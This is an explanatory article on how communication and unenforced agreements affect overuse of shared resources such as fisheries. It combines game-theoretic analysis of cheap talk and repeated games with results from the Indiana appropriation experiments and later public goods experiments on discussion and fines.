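# Communication and negotiated agreements in shared-resource dilemmas

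## The shared-resource dilemma and the role of communication

A common-pool resource has two properties: it is hard to keep people from using it, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. A fishery is the standard example, but forests, pastures, irrigation systems, groundwater and the atmosphere also qualify. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) places these resources between public goods, which share the first property, and private goods, which share the second. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on how people govern common-pool resources.

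Fishers who share a lake have a reason to overfish it. A fisher who stays out for an extra day keeps all of the extra catch, while the other fishers bear most of the resulting loss of fish. Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which the group is worse off when each person does what is best for themselves than when everyone shows restraint. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous as the "tragedy of the commons", and many analysts concluded that users cannot escape it unless an outside authority imposes rules.

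Users of a lake can, however, talk to one another and reach an agreement, which is a harvesting plan they have all accepted. The plan can give each user a quota, the amount they may take in one round or season. Taking more than the agreed amount is a breach. If nobody enforces the agreement, game theorists call the messages behind it cheap talk, because they bind nobody and do not change the payoffs. Researchers have studied since the 1970s whether unenforced agreements prevent overuse, and computer scientists now ask the same question about artificial agents that share a simulated resource.

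*The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* (Gardner, Ostrom and Walker, 1990) retells a case from Sri Lanka, documented by the anthropologist Paul Alexander, that shows the dilemma from one family's point of view. In the early 1900s the fishers of a small village worked about 20 large beach nets in a fixed rotation and made a steady profit. Each net had eight owners, so a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited that share jointly, each got 1/320. If one of them joined in building a twenty-first net, each got 1/168. The crew had to use the nets one after another, and the beach had room for 20 to 30 at most. Beyond that, a new net mainly moved fish from other families' shares to its owners'. A growing population, a new road, a steep rise in the price of fish and a legal limit that officials did not enforce all helped increase the number of nets. By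 1971 there were 100, each worth about three years of a household's income, and the average net was used seven times a year.

Not every shared fishery ends up like this. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker reserve the word dilemma for cases where the users' choices leave them worse off and some feasible joint plan would do better. If few people want the fish, nobody needs an agreement. The Sri Lankan rotation worked for decades, so in its early years the users had solved their dilemma themselves.

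### The Indiana appropriation game

In the late 1980s, Ostrom and two economists at Indiana University, Roy Gardner and James Walker, turned this problem into a laboratory game based on Scott Gordon's 1954 model of an open fishery. They called it an appropriation game, after the economists' word for withdrawing units from a resource.

Eight people each receive 10 tokens per round, or 25 in a second version. Each token is like a working day that can be spent in a factory or fishing on a lake. A token spent in the factory earns 5 cents. Tokens spent on the lake share its yield equally, and that yield is 23X − 0.25X² cents when the group puts in X tokens in total. Each lake token therefore earns 23 − 0.25X cents, which is nearly 23 cents when hardly anyone is fishing and falls by a quarter of a cent with every token added. The participants' instructions describe two markets rather than a lake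 and a factory, and tables show the returns. Participants choose privately, and after each round they learn the group's total but not what each person put in. Ostrom's 1999 article prints the coefficient 0.25 as 25, evidently because a decimal point was lost. *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource* (Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, 2014) gives the correct value, which is the only one that reproduces the results Ostrom states.

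The group optimum is the total harvest with the highest combined payoff for the users. Each token used on the lake could have earned 5 cents at the factory, so the group's net gain from using X tokens there is 23X − 0.25X² − 5X, or 18X − 0.25X². The amount added by one more token, 18 − 0.5X cents, falls to zero at X = 36. At that point the group earns 324 cents more per round than it would from the factory alone.

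The calculation is different for a single user maximizing their own gain. If the seven others put in a total of Y tokens, a user who adds x tokens gains x(18 − 0.25(Y + x)) cents over the factory wage, which is largest at x = 36 − Y/2. In a Nash equilibrium, no user can gain by changing only their own choice, so all eight must be making this best reply at once. If everyone puts in the same amount, Y = 7x, so x = 36 − 3.5x and x = 8. The group then puts in 64 tokens and gains 128 cents, about 39 percent of the maximum. With the others at 56 tokens, a user who puts in seven or nine tokens instead of eight earns a quarter of a cent less.

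| Total tokens on the lake | Cents per lake token | Group's gain over the factory wage, in cents | Earnings per user, in cents, with 10 tokens and equal harvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 50 |
| 36 (group optimum) | 14 | 324 | 90.5 |
| 64 (Nash equilibrium) | 7 | 128 | 66 |
| 72 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| 80 (every token) | 3 | −160 | 30 |

The 39 percent figure counts only the gain from the lake. Buckley and colleagues also calculate total earnings, including factory wages. By that measure, a group whose members have 10 tokens each still earns 73 percent of the maximum at the Nash equilibrium. The same behaviour can therefore look like a severe or a moderate loss, so percentages from different laboratories are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

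The formula also shows how breaking an agreement changes everyone's earnings. Suppose the eight users agree to put in 36 tokens, or 4.5 each. If all comply, each gains 40.5 cents over the factory wage. If one user instead puts in all 10 tokens, that user gains about 76 cents and each of the others about 34. The breach earns one user about 36 cents more and costs the other seven about 43 cents in total. When each user has 25 tokens, the temptation is greater. The most profitable breach is then to put in about 20 tokens, which gains the user over 102 cents and leaves each of the others with 23. The experimenters paid out half of these amounts in the 25-token version to keep earnings similar. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, likens the two versions to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and with chain saws.

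### A stock that regrows

In the Indiana game, the lake starts every round equally full, so overuse costs the users money only in the round in which it happens. In a real lake, next year's catch depends on the fish that this year's boats leave in the water.

In a simple example, a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season doubles, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, the fishers can take 50 tonnes every year, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. That 50 is the sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest that leaves the stock no smaller in the next round. If they take 60, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. If they take 60 again, the remaining 20 grow to 40, so a quota that was only 10 tonnes above the threshold in the first year is larger than the whole stock by the third. The threshold falls with the stock, from 50 to 40 to 20 tonnes.

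Gardner and colleagues call the sharing of a given yield an appropriation problem and the upkeep of the stock that produces it a provision problem. In a lake fishery, for example, appropriation concerns the flow of fish out of the lake, and researchers can analyse it one round at a time. Provision extends across rounds, and some of the damage may be permanent. In coastal groundwater basins in Southern California, for instance, pumping beyond the safe yield draws in salt water and destroys the basin's capacity to store drinking water. In practice, users with a provision problem nearly always have an appropriation problem as well.

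Researchers reasonably speak of depletion in both cases, because each user's extra harvest comes partly from what the others would have earned, and the group ends up with less than it would have had through restraint. In the one-round game, though, users deplete the profit from the resource, which economists call rent dissipation. The Sri Lankan villagers lost profit because their nets sat idle, whether or not the fish grew scarce. When the resource is a stock that regrows, users can lose the resource itself.

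This difference affects how much room a group has to learn. Indiana participants could overfish, watch the return fall, cut back and try again. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, made recovery less certain by adding a chance that heavy use would destroy the resource. The threat of collapse was evidently not enough to produce restraint. Wherever equilibrium play carried a real risk of destruction, the groups destroyed the resource every time, usually fairly quickly. Some versions had a second equilibrium that was completely safe and nearly as profitable as the optimum, but the groups did not settle there.

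### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Much of the evidence on communication comes from two other games, which are similar but not identical to a shared fishery. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In the appropriation game, the number of tokens it is best for a user to put in falls as the others put in more. If the seven others put in 56 tokens in total, the user's best reply is 8; if they put in 70, it is 1; if they put in only 31.5, it is about 20, or as close to that as the user's tokens allow. This is a problem for agreements, because a believable promise of restraint from everyone else makes overfishing more attractive to a selfish user.

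In a public goods game, each player decides how much to give to a common project whose benefits everyone shares, regardless of who contributed. Faysse (2005) explains that the group provides too little because each contributor bears the full cost of giving but receives only a fraction of the benefit. If there are four players and each token given returns half a token to every player, the giver loses half a token while the group as a whole gains one. Selfish players therefore give nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone gives everything. Digging out a shared irrigation canal is roughly this kind of problem, but dividing the canal's water is not, because a litre used on one field is unavailable to the next.

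Players can easily see what full cooperation means in a prisoner's dilemma, where it is not defecting, and in a public goods game, where it is contributing everything they have. Fishers who share a stock must first work out a total catch that is neither too small nor too large, and then divide it. A public goods experiment can therefore show that people keep their promises, but it provides little evidence about whether they can work out what to promise.

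Some shared-resource problems have a different structure. Gardner and colleagues borrow an example from the political theorist Michael Taylor, in which two neighbouring farmers depend on the same dikes. If either farmer could maintain the dikes alone, and neglect would ruin both, each would prefer that the other do the work but would do it alone rather than face a flood. Game theorists call this Chicken. If the work requires both farmers, each is willing to do it as long as the other is, which makes it a game of Assurance. Cooperation is easier to achieve through communication in an Assurance game, because neither farmer gains by breaking their word.

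### What an agreement has to settle

An agreement on a fishery has to settle how much the users will take in total, how they will divide it, and what happens if someone breaks the agreement. Groups can get stuck on any of these, and settling one does not guarantee that they will settle the others.

Players in the Indiana game can calculate the total because they all know the formula, but real fishers have to guess how many fish there are and how fast they breed.

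Dividing the resource is difficult even among identical users. Thirty-six tokens shared among eight people is 4.5 each. If tokens cannot be split, four people must take five and four must take four. The extra token is worth 9 cents, so the group needs a rotation or some goodwill. Fishing spots also differ in quality, and water reaches the top of a canal before the bottom. Thakali farmers in Nepal settled the order of watering with a rhyme, "barley from the top, buckwheat from the bottom." The fields nearest the source get water first for barley and last for buckwheat.

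An agreement can benefit the group even if some users don't join it. Buckley and colleagues calculate that in the 10-token game, if six users limit themselves to a combined 24 tokens and the other two put in all of theirs, the group still gets 95 percent of the maximum gain, although the two outsiders do far better than the six. When each user has 25 tokens, a partial coalition of this kind secures only 48 percent.

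Users have to notice a breach before they can respond to it. Indiana participants who agreed on 36 tokens and then saw a total of 42 knew that somebody had broken the agreement, but not who. They could scold the whole group, abandon the agreement, or keep to it and hope that others would too. If users can identify who broke the agreement, they may also impose a sanction, meaning a material penalty such as a fine rather than a verbal reproach.

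How well users can deal with these matters depends partly on how they communicate. Researchers have studied five main forms of communication. In the Indiana experiments, participants talked openly. They left their terminals, discussed face to face what to do, and returned to make their choices in private. Some groups could meet once, some before every round, and some only after enough members had paid for the meeting. Buckley and colleagues examine a game in which twelve people communicated through text chat. A more limited form is the numerical announcement, in which each user states an intended harvest and sees the others' figures but exchanges no words. Users can propose a quota this way, but they cannot easily criticize others or explain their reasons.

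The remaining two forms belong to artificial agents. A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Researchers can give it a message channel, an extra action that sends symbols for other agents to observe. The symbols have no meaning at the start, so the agents have to learn how to use them while learning the rest of the task. A language-model agent uses a large language model to read the situation as text, write messages in ordinary sentences and choose how much to harvest. It can therefore propose a total harvest and argue over the shares from the first round.

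None of this alters the payoffs. A user who has promised to put in 4.5 tokens still gains 76 cents by putting in ten, compared with 40.5 cents by keeping the promise, and the other seven users can make the same calculation. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner observe in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) that political theorists have often assumed people in this position cannot make credible commitments unless an outside party enforces them. Yet many users of real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems do commit themselves without such a party. This raises the question of why promises that nobody enforces would change how much people take.

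## What game theory predicts for non-binding agreements

Under the standard assumptions of game theory, promises that nobody enforces change nothing. A prisoner's dilemma shows why. Two fishers share a lake for a single season, and each can hold back or overfish. If both hold back, each earns 8, and if both overfish, each earns 4. If only one overfishes, that fisher earns 12 and the other earns nothing. A fisher therefore earns 4 more by overfishing, whatever the other does (12 instead of 8, or 4 instead of 0). Game theorists call such an action dominant, and two selfish fishers will both overfish.

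### Promises in a single round

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) sets out two tests for a statement such as a fisher's promise to limit their catch. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If a woman hopes to eat with a friend and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both tests.

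The fisher's promise meets neither condition. A fisher whose partner believes the promise still earns 4 more by breaking it. A fisher who plans to overfish wants to be believed as much as an honest one does, since the partner's restraint is worth 8 to either of them. The listener can therefore learn nothing from the promise. Even a listener who believed it would overfish, because overfishing is the best reply whether or not the other fisher shows restraint.

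Game theory predicts that people will take as much after talking as they would have without talking. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment that fits this prediction well. One of two anonymous students marked on a paper form which move they intended to make, and then both moved. Senders announced cooperation 79 percent of the time, but only about one in ten of them followed through, and receivers cooperated just as rarely. However, marking a form is minimal communication, so the result does not show how a conversation would affect cooperation.

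The Indiana game has no dominant action, but the conclusion is the same. If users can put in fractions of a token, the only equilibrium is eight tokens each, and a promise to put in 4.5 is not self-committing. Each user's best reply shrinks as the others harvest more, so a purely selfish user who expected to be believed would announce a large harvest to make the others cut back. An experimenter could check whether people open with such threats or with proposals for restraint.

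### When listeners have reason to believe a message

Cheap talk can convey information. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a worker knows whether she is suited to a demanding job or an easy one. Both she and her employer want her in the right job, so she can tell the truth. But there is also an equilibrium in which the employer ignores whatever she says and she, knowing this, may say anything. Neither can gain by changing their own behaviour alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

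Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd between people who share a language and an interest in being understood. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, talk can fail because listeners don't believe it, as in the fishers' dilemma, but not because they misunderstand it. Babbling is a more practical worry for reinforcement learners, which have no ordinary meanings to start from.

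*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the middle ground between full trust and babbling when a sender knows something and a receiver acts on the sender's message. Suppose a fisher has surveyed a lake and knows the safe catch, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 tonnes. A manager who knows only this range will set the season's limit. The manager wants the limit to match the safe catch, but the fisher wants it to be 5 tonnes higher. Exact reports cannot work, because if the manager were going to believe them, the fisher would add 5 tonnes to the true figure.

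A vague report can be credible even when a precise one is not. Suppose a fisher knows the safe catch and wants a limit 5 tonnes above it, while the manager knows only that the safe catch is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 tonnes. If each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal limit, then in the most informative equilibrium the fisher reports only whether the safe catch is below about 13 tonnes, between 13 and 47, or above 47. The manager sets the limit at the middle of the reported range, which is about 7, 30 or 73 tonnes. A fisher who knows the safe catch is 40 tonnes would like a limit of 45, but exaggerating would raise the limit to 73, which is further from 45 than 30 is, so the fisher reports honestly. If the fisher wanted a limit 25 tonnes or more above the safe catch, no report would carry any information. Crawford and Sobel show that talk becomes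 more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

Users of a shared resource may well have similar interests in knowing how large the stock is, but their interests conflict over how much each harvests, because each wants the others to take less. Talk among selfish users should therefore be more informative about the resource than about their harvest plans. An experiment could compare the two.

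In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann described two hunters who can each go after a stag or rabbits. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts rabbits gets 7 if the other also hunts rabbits and 8 if the other hunts the stag. Both hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, so a promise to do so is self-committing, meaning that a hunter who expects the other to believe it does best to keep it. It is not self-signalling, because a hunter who intends to catch rabbits also wants the promise believed, to get 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still help the hunters.

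Charness tested this with games of the same form. When one player sent a written message and then moved, both players made the better choice in 86 percent of pairs, compared with 13 to 21 percent without messages. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, the results came closer to Aumann's prediction. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark and colleagues let both players send messages. Players announced the better choice 81 percent of the time but made it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without communication. The problem Aumann identified therefore makes talk less effective in some settings, but not useless. The fishers face a harder problem than the hunters, because mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in a single season.

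### A known number of rounds

Repetition lets fishers respond to a breach the next season, but in theory this does not prevent overfishing if they know which season is the last. Suppose two fishers know that the lake will close after ten seasons. In the tenth season, neither can be punished later, so both overfish. In the ninth, both know that they will overfish in the tenth whatever they do now, so they overfish then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, carries back to the first season, and promises do not change any step of it.

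The argument needs several assumptions besides selfishness. Both fishers must know which season is the last, know that the other knows it, and so on without end, a condition game theorists call common knowledge. It must also be common knowledge that both are selfish and able to follow the reasoning. The single-season game must have only one equilibrium. If it had two, the fishers could agree to play the better one in the last season only if both had held back earlier, and this could sustain some restraint. The version above also assumes that each season's payoffs do not depend on earlier catches.

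A stock that regrows violates that last assumption, but game theory still predicts that selfish users will overfish it. In the final season, nobody has a reason to leave fish in the water. In the season before, each fisher knows that others will catch most of what anyone spares. Users have to work out the value of the remaining stock for each season, reasoning backwards from the last.

Backward induction predicts 64 tokens in every round of the Indiana game, no matter how long the game is or how often the participants meet to talk. But *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

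### Agreements without a known end

If nobody knows which season will be the last, the induction cannot start. The discount factor δ is the weight a fisher puts on next season's earnings relative to this season's. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be no next season, or both. Suppose the two fishers agree to hold back until someone overfishes, and to overfish in every season after that. A fisher who breaks the agreement earns 4 more this season and 4 less in every later season. The later losses are worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today, so keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if δ is 1/2 or more.

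In the 10-token Indiana game, a user who breaches the optimal agreement gains about 36 cents once. If the group then returns to investing 64 tokens in total, that user loses 24.5 cents in every later round. The agreement holds if the discount factor δ is at least 0.59, or at least 0.72 when each user has 25 tokens. Users only need to see the group's total investment to carry out this threat.

However, repetition makes too many outcomes possible. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) examines a result that game theorists had long known informally. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. For the two fishers, that includes restraint in every season and many less profitable patterns. Overfishing in every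 season also remains an equilibrium, however patient they are.

Talk can help here because players who cannot communicate have to guess which equilibrium the others are playing. A proposal to hold back for as long as everyone else does is self-committing but, as Farrell and Rabin point out, not self-signalling, because a fisher who plans to cheat at once earns 12 in the first season if the partner accepts and only 4 otherwise. They nevertheless doubt that such proposals are harmless between competing firms, and note that antitrust law forbids competitors to discuss prices. If talk works by selecting an equilibrium, it should help much more when the chance of another round is above the threshold than when it is below.

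Talk can also undermine the threat that enforces the agreement. After a breach, both fishers face earning 4 every season from then on. The cheat can propose that they return to earning 8 each, and the victim gains by accepting. A fisher who foresees this has little to fear from cheating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof only if it never prescribes a course of play that leaves both players worse off than another course within the same equilibrium.

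Two fishers can meet this condition with a penalty that benefits the victim. For one season the cheat holds back while the victim overfishes, and then both return to restraint. The victim earns 12 in that season, so has no reason to waive the penalty. The cheat gains 4 from the breach but loses 8 one season later, so the penalty deters a breach if δ is at least 1/2. If the cheat refuses to hold back, the victim demands the same penalty the next season, which makes refusal unprofitable for the same values of δ. The chance to renegotiate therefore does not make restraint harder for these two fishers to sustain. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with the general result for the prisoner's dilemma and stress that it is unusual. In other games, the chance to renegotiate rules out some agreements that players could otherwise sustain.

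In a larger group, the difficulty is identifying who cheated. In the Indiana game, seven users could make a cheat spend one round in the factory while they put a total of 48 tokens into the fishery. Each of the seven would gain about 41 cents over the factory wage, slightly more than under the original agreement, so they would not want to cancel the punishment. But the participants could not tell whom to exclude. They could punish cheating only by returning to heavy fishing, which hurt everyone and was therefore open to renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their definition suits more than two players, because some players could make a deal without the rest.

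The theory has the awkward implication for experiments that a group that can talk only before play should keep its agreement better than one that can also meet after each breach, at least when nobody can tell who broke the agreement.

### Doubt about the other player

Even with a known last round, a little doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player sees a small chance that the other is not a calculating maximizer but plays tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A calculating player therefore has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because an unprovoked defection would reveal their type and both players would defect from then on. When many rounds remain, the loss of future cooperation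 outweighs the gain from a single defection.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the strength of the initial doubt but not on the length of the game. With the two fishers' payoffs and a 10 percent chance of tit-for-tat, a calculating fisher is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 82 seasons remain. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer. The doubt need not be sincere. Even if each player knows that the other is calculating, both can gain by keeping up the pretence, as long as it is not common knowledge that they are calculating.

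In a repeated game where a player might be committed to tit-for-tat, promises reveal little because a calculating player would make the same ones, so players can learn about each other only from conduct. Talk can matter more in a variant where each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Both cooperation until the last few rounds and constant defection are equilibria in that variant. Even two players who both have that preference will cooperate only if each expects the other to, and a conversation could create that expectation.

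The models with tit-for-tat predict that players will cooperate early and stop near the announced end. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model and found that it predicted play well. Fudenberg and Maskin caution that, by changing the kind of unusual player people suspect they might be facing, a theorist can justify any outcome that endless repetition could support, however small the suspicion is. The theory is therefore testable only if researchers specify that player in advance.

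### A cost of breaking promises

All the arguments so far assume that breaking a promise does not in itself make a person worse off. Suppose instead that breaking one feels as bad as losing c units of earnings. The table shows a fisher's payoff in the single-season game when both have promised to hold back.

| Fisher's choice | Partner's choice | No cost | Cost always applies | Cost applies only if the partner kept the promise |
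|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Breaks it | Keeps the promise | 12 | 12 − c | 12 − c |
| Keeps the promise | Breaks it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks it | Breaks it | 4 | 4 − c | 4 |

If a fisher who breaks the promise always loses c, whatever the partner does, keeping the promise becomes dominant once c exceeds 4, because a breach would otherwise gain 4 in either case. The dilemma then disappears, and a fisher doesn't need to guess what the partner will do.

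Minkler and Miceli (2002), in *Lying, Integrity, and Cooperation*, model this kind of cost as a loss of personal integrity, which people suffer even when they lie to a liar. The cost varies from person to person and others cannot observe it, so people with little integrity can make the same promises as everyone else. With the fishers' payoffs, a person who will keep a promise earns 8 with a reliable partner and nothing with an unreliable one. If that person could instead walk away with 4, playing would be worthwhile only if at least half of all partners were reliable. Minkler and Miceli find a similar threshold for integrity in the population, above which everyone makes promises and below which nobody does.

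The result is different if people feel bad only about breaking a promise to someone who kept theirs. Once c exceeds 4, each fisher does best by matching what the partner does, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both keep the promise and one where both break it. A fisher should keep the promise only if the chance that the partner will do so is at least 4/c, which is 80 percent when c is 5 and 50 percent when c is 8. Farrell and Rabin suggest that many people play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes in roughly this way, as if they wanted to cooperate provided the other person did.

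Aumann's objection applies when c is between 4 and 8. A fisher who intends to cheat then still wants the partner to believe the promise, because 12 − c is more than 4. The promise is self-committing but not self-signalling, as in the stag hunt. If c is greater than 8, deceiving the partner is worse than mutual overfishing, so only a fisher who means to keep the promise wants the partner to believe it.

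An experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of cost by telling some participants that their partner has already broken the agreement. If the cost always applies, participants who were going to keep their word will still do so. If it applies only when the partner has kept the agreement, they will break it too, and one visible breach in a group could lead to others.

Miettinen's *Promises and Conventions* builds on the conditional version. In his model, players feel guilt only if they break an agreement, and the guilt grows with the harm the breach does and with the generosity of the agreement. He finds that when more restraint by one player increases the other's temptation to take more, the most profitable agreements tend to be the hardest to keep.

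Miettinen's model has two players, but the Indiana formula shows the same tension with eight. If the users agree on 48 tokens, or six each, instead of the optimal 36, a user's gain from putting in all 10 tokens falls from about 36 cents to 14, while the cost to the others hardly changes. The group still gets 89 percent of the maximum gain. A group that relies on guilt might therefore do better with a quota slightly above the optimum, which an experimenter could test by assigning different quotas. Miettinen finds support in public goods experiments, where groups that talked contributed nearly everything when each contribution was worth the same, but fell well short of the optimum when each additional contribution was worth less than the last.

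Charness and Dufwenberg propose a different explanation for why people keep promises, which they call guilt aversion. People feel guilty when they believe they are letting others down, so their guilt depends on what they think the other person expects. Promising to cooperate makes them more likely to do so because it raises those expectations. If people instead dislike breaking their word for its own sake, the other person's expectations should not matter. To separate the two motives, an experimenter would have to change what the other person expects while leaving the promise unchanged.

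## Laboratory experiments with face-to-face talk

The Indiana experiments tested whether discussion changes harvests when it does not change the payoffs. Eight people played ten rounds of the appropriation game in silence. The experimenters then told them they could talk openly, face to face, before each remaining round. They still made their decisions in private and saw only the group's total afterwards. Ostrom and colleagues published the experiments in 1992. *Rules, games, and common-pool resources* (Ostrom, Gardner and Walker, 1994) has one chapter on communication and another on sanctions.

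Groups that could not talk and had 10 tokens per person earned 37 percent of the maximum gain from the lake, close to the 39 percent that theory predicts. The predicted equilibrium is the same when each person has 25 tokens, but those groups earned −3 percent on average, so they would have done slightly better by staying out of the lake. Their earnings were furthest below the prediction in the early rounds and moved towards it later.

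Overall results in the 10-token games closely matched the prediction, but Ostrom reports that participants rarely put in eight tokens, the equilibrium choice. Afterwards, some described a rule of thumb: put in more if a lake token had earned over 5 cents in the last round, and less if it had earned under 5. Some put in all ten tokens whenever the return was above 5 cents. Harvests therefore rose until the return collapsed, then fell, then rose again. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed simulated users with such rules and got the same cycles and the same gap between the 10-token and 25-token games. People who overuse a resource when they can't talk may therefore be confused as well as selfish, and discussion could help with either problem.

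### Discussion before every round

The 10-token groups earned close to 100 percent of the maximum once they could talk. In only 19 of 368 decisions, or 5 percent, did participants put in more than they had agreed to. Each round had eight decisions, so at least 27 of the 46 rounds had no breach.

The 25-token groups improved from −3 to 62 percent, with considerable variation between groups, and participants broke the agreement in 13 percent of decisions, or about one user per round. Part of the difference between the two versions arises because a larger endowment makes breaking the agreement more tempting and each breach more harmful to everyone else. If a group agrees on the optimal 4.5 tokens each and one user in the 10-token game puts in everything, the group still gets about 98 percent of the maximum. In the 25-token game, one user who makes the most profitable breach, of about 20 tokens,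 cuts the group's gain to 81 percent, and two such users cut it to 26 percent.

Participants usually began by discussing which total harvest would earn the group the most, then agreed on how to divide it. Ostrom does not describe anyone announcing a large harvest to make the others cut back, as a purely selfish user might. When the total exceeded the agreed figure, participants scolded a culprit they could not identify. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". In many cases, such a reproach was enough to bring people who had broken the agreement back to it.

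Other 25-token groups could talk only once and then played the remaining rounds in silence. According to Ostrom's 2002 chapter, these groups reached 55 percent of the maximum, compared with 73 percent for groups that talked before every round and 21 percent for groups that never talked. Participants who had talked once broke their agreement in 25 percent of decisions, about twice the rate in groups that kept meeting.

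The Indiana participants used their meetings after a breach to repair the agreement, although the theory of renegotiation implies that a chance to meet then should weaken it.

In another version, a group could talk only if its members first raised a set sum through voluntary contributions. A selfish user would leave the payment to others, particularly for a conversation that should be worthless. These groups nevertheless earned about 80 percent of the maximum, compared with 34 percent for silent groups.

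The standard theory's prediction of 64 tokens in every round depends on a known last round. But Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, describe the last Indiana round as randomly selected and not announced in advance. If so, even selfish users might have held back for fear that a breach would permanently bring back heavy fishing. Ostrom's evidence against this explanation is that participants responded to breaches by complaining, and most of them kept to the agreement rather than returning to heavy fishing.

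### Fines with and without discussion

After ten silent rounds, participants in some 25-token groups learned that they could fine each other. Depending on the session, a user could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another user. Each round, participants saw how much every user had put in, with users identified only by a computer number. Selfish users would never pay to fine anyone, because the payer bears the cost while the whole group benefits from any restraint that follows.

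Participants fined each other often, and more so when the fee for fining was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. They mostly fined the heaviest users. A few fines went to people who had used the resource less than the others, apparently because someone who had been fined suspected them of imposing that fine. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge".

The table gives the group's gain as a percentage of the maximum, with the gain after fees and fines in brackets where Ostrom reports it. Her two accounts give different averages for some of the designs, especially for the silent groups, so figures should be compared only within a column.

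| Groups with 25 tokens per person | Ostrom, *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* | Ostrom, 2002 chapter | Decisions that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3 | 21 | – |
| One discussion | – | 55 | 25% |
| Discussion before every round | 62 | 73 | 13% |
| Fines, no talk | 39 | 37 (9) | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 85 (69) | 85 (67) | – |
| Group chose its own quota and fines | 93 | 93 (90) | 4% |
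| Group did not adopt its own agreement | 56 | – | 42% |

Without talk, the fees and fines used up most or all of what the group gained from restraint. Fines worked much better after a single discussion, but once their costs are subtracted, those groups did about as well as groups that had no fines but could talk before every round. The comparison is also flawed because users in the groups with fines could see each individual harvest, while users in the groups that only talked could see only the total. Some of the improvement from 55 to 85 percent may have come from that extra information.

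Groups that wrote their own rules got the best results. The experimenters invited back people who had already played the silent game and the game with fines, and let each group decide whether to use fines, how large to make them and how much each member should harvest. Four of the six groups agreed to use fines, which ranged from 10 cents to a dollar. These four groups earned 93 percent of the maximum. They rarely needed to impose fines, so fees and fines took only 3 percentage points of that.

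In the two groups that did not adopt an agreement of their own, 42 percent of decisions were breaches, yet the groups still earned 56 percent. Most of those breaches must have been small, because if three of the eight users had put in 20 tokens each while the rest kept to 4.5, the group would have earned less than it could have made at the factory.

This experiment can't establish that people obey rules because they chose them, since the groups themselves chose whether to adopt fines. People who trust each other enough to agree on fines might have kept a promise without them. There were also only six groups, all of them experienced.

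### Later tests of talk and punishment

Bochet and colleagues avoided the problem of the unknown last round by using a ten-round public goods game. Students at Brown University played in groups of four. Each round, a player received 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar given to a common account paid 40 cents to each member. Each player would earn 16 dollars per round if everybody gave everything and 10 if nobody gave anything. Some groups talked face to face for five minutes, only before the first round. In some groups, with or without talk, players could also pay 25 cents to take a dollar from another member after seeing what each had given.

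| | No punishment | Punishment possible |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | 12.85 | 12.52 |
| One face-to-face discussion | 15.77 | 15.74 |

*Average earnings per player per round, in experimental dollars, in the experiment by Bochet and colleagues.*

Punishment alone raised giving from 48 to 69 percent of players' money, but the cost of punishing cancelled the benefit. About a fifth of the punishments targeted people who had given more than their group's average. High contributors tended to give less after someone punished them.

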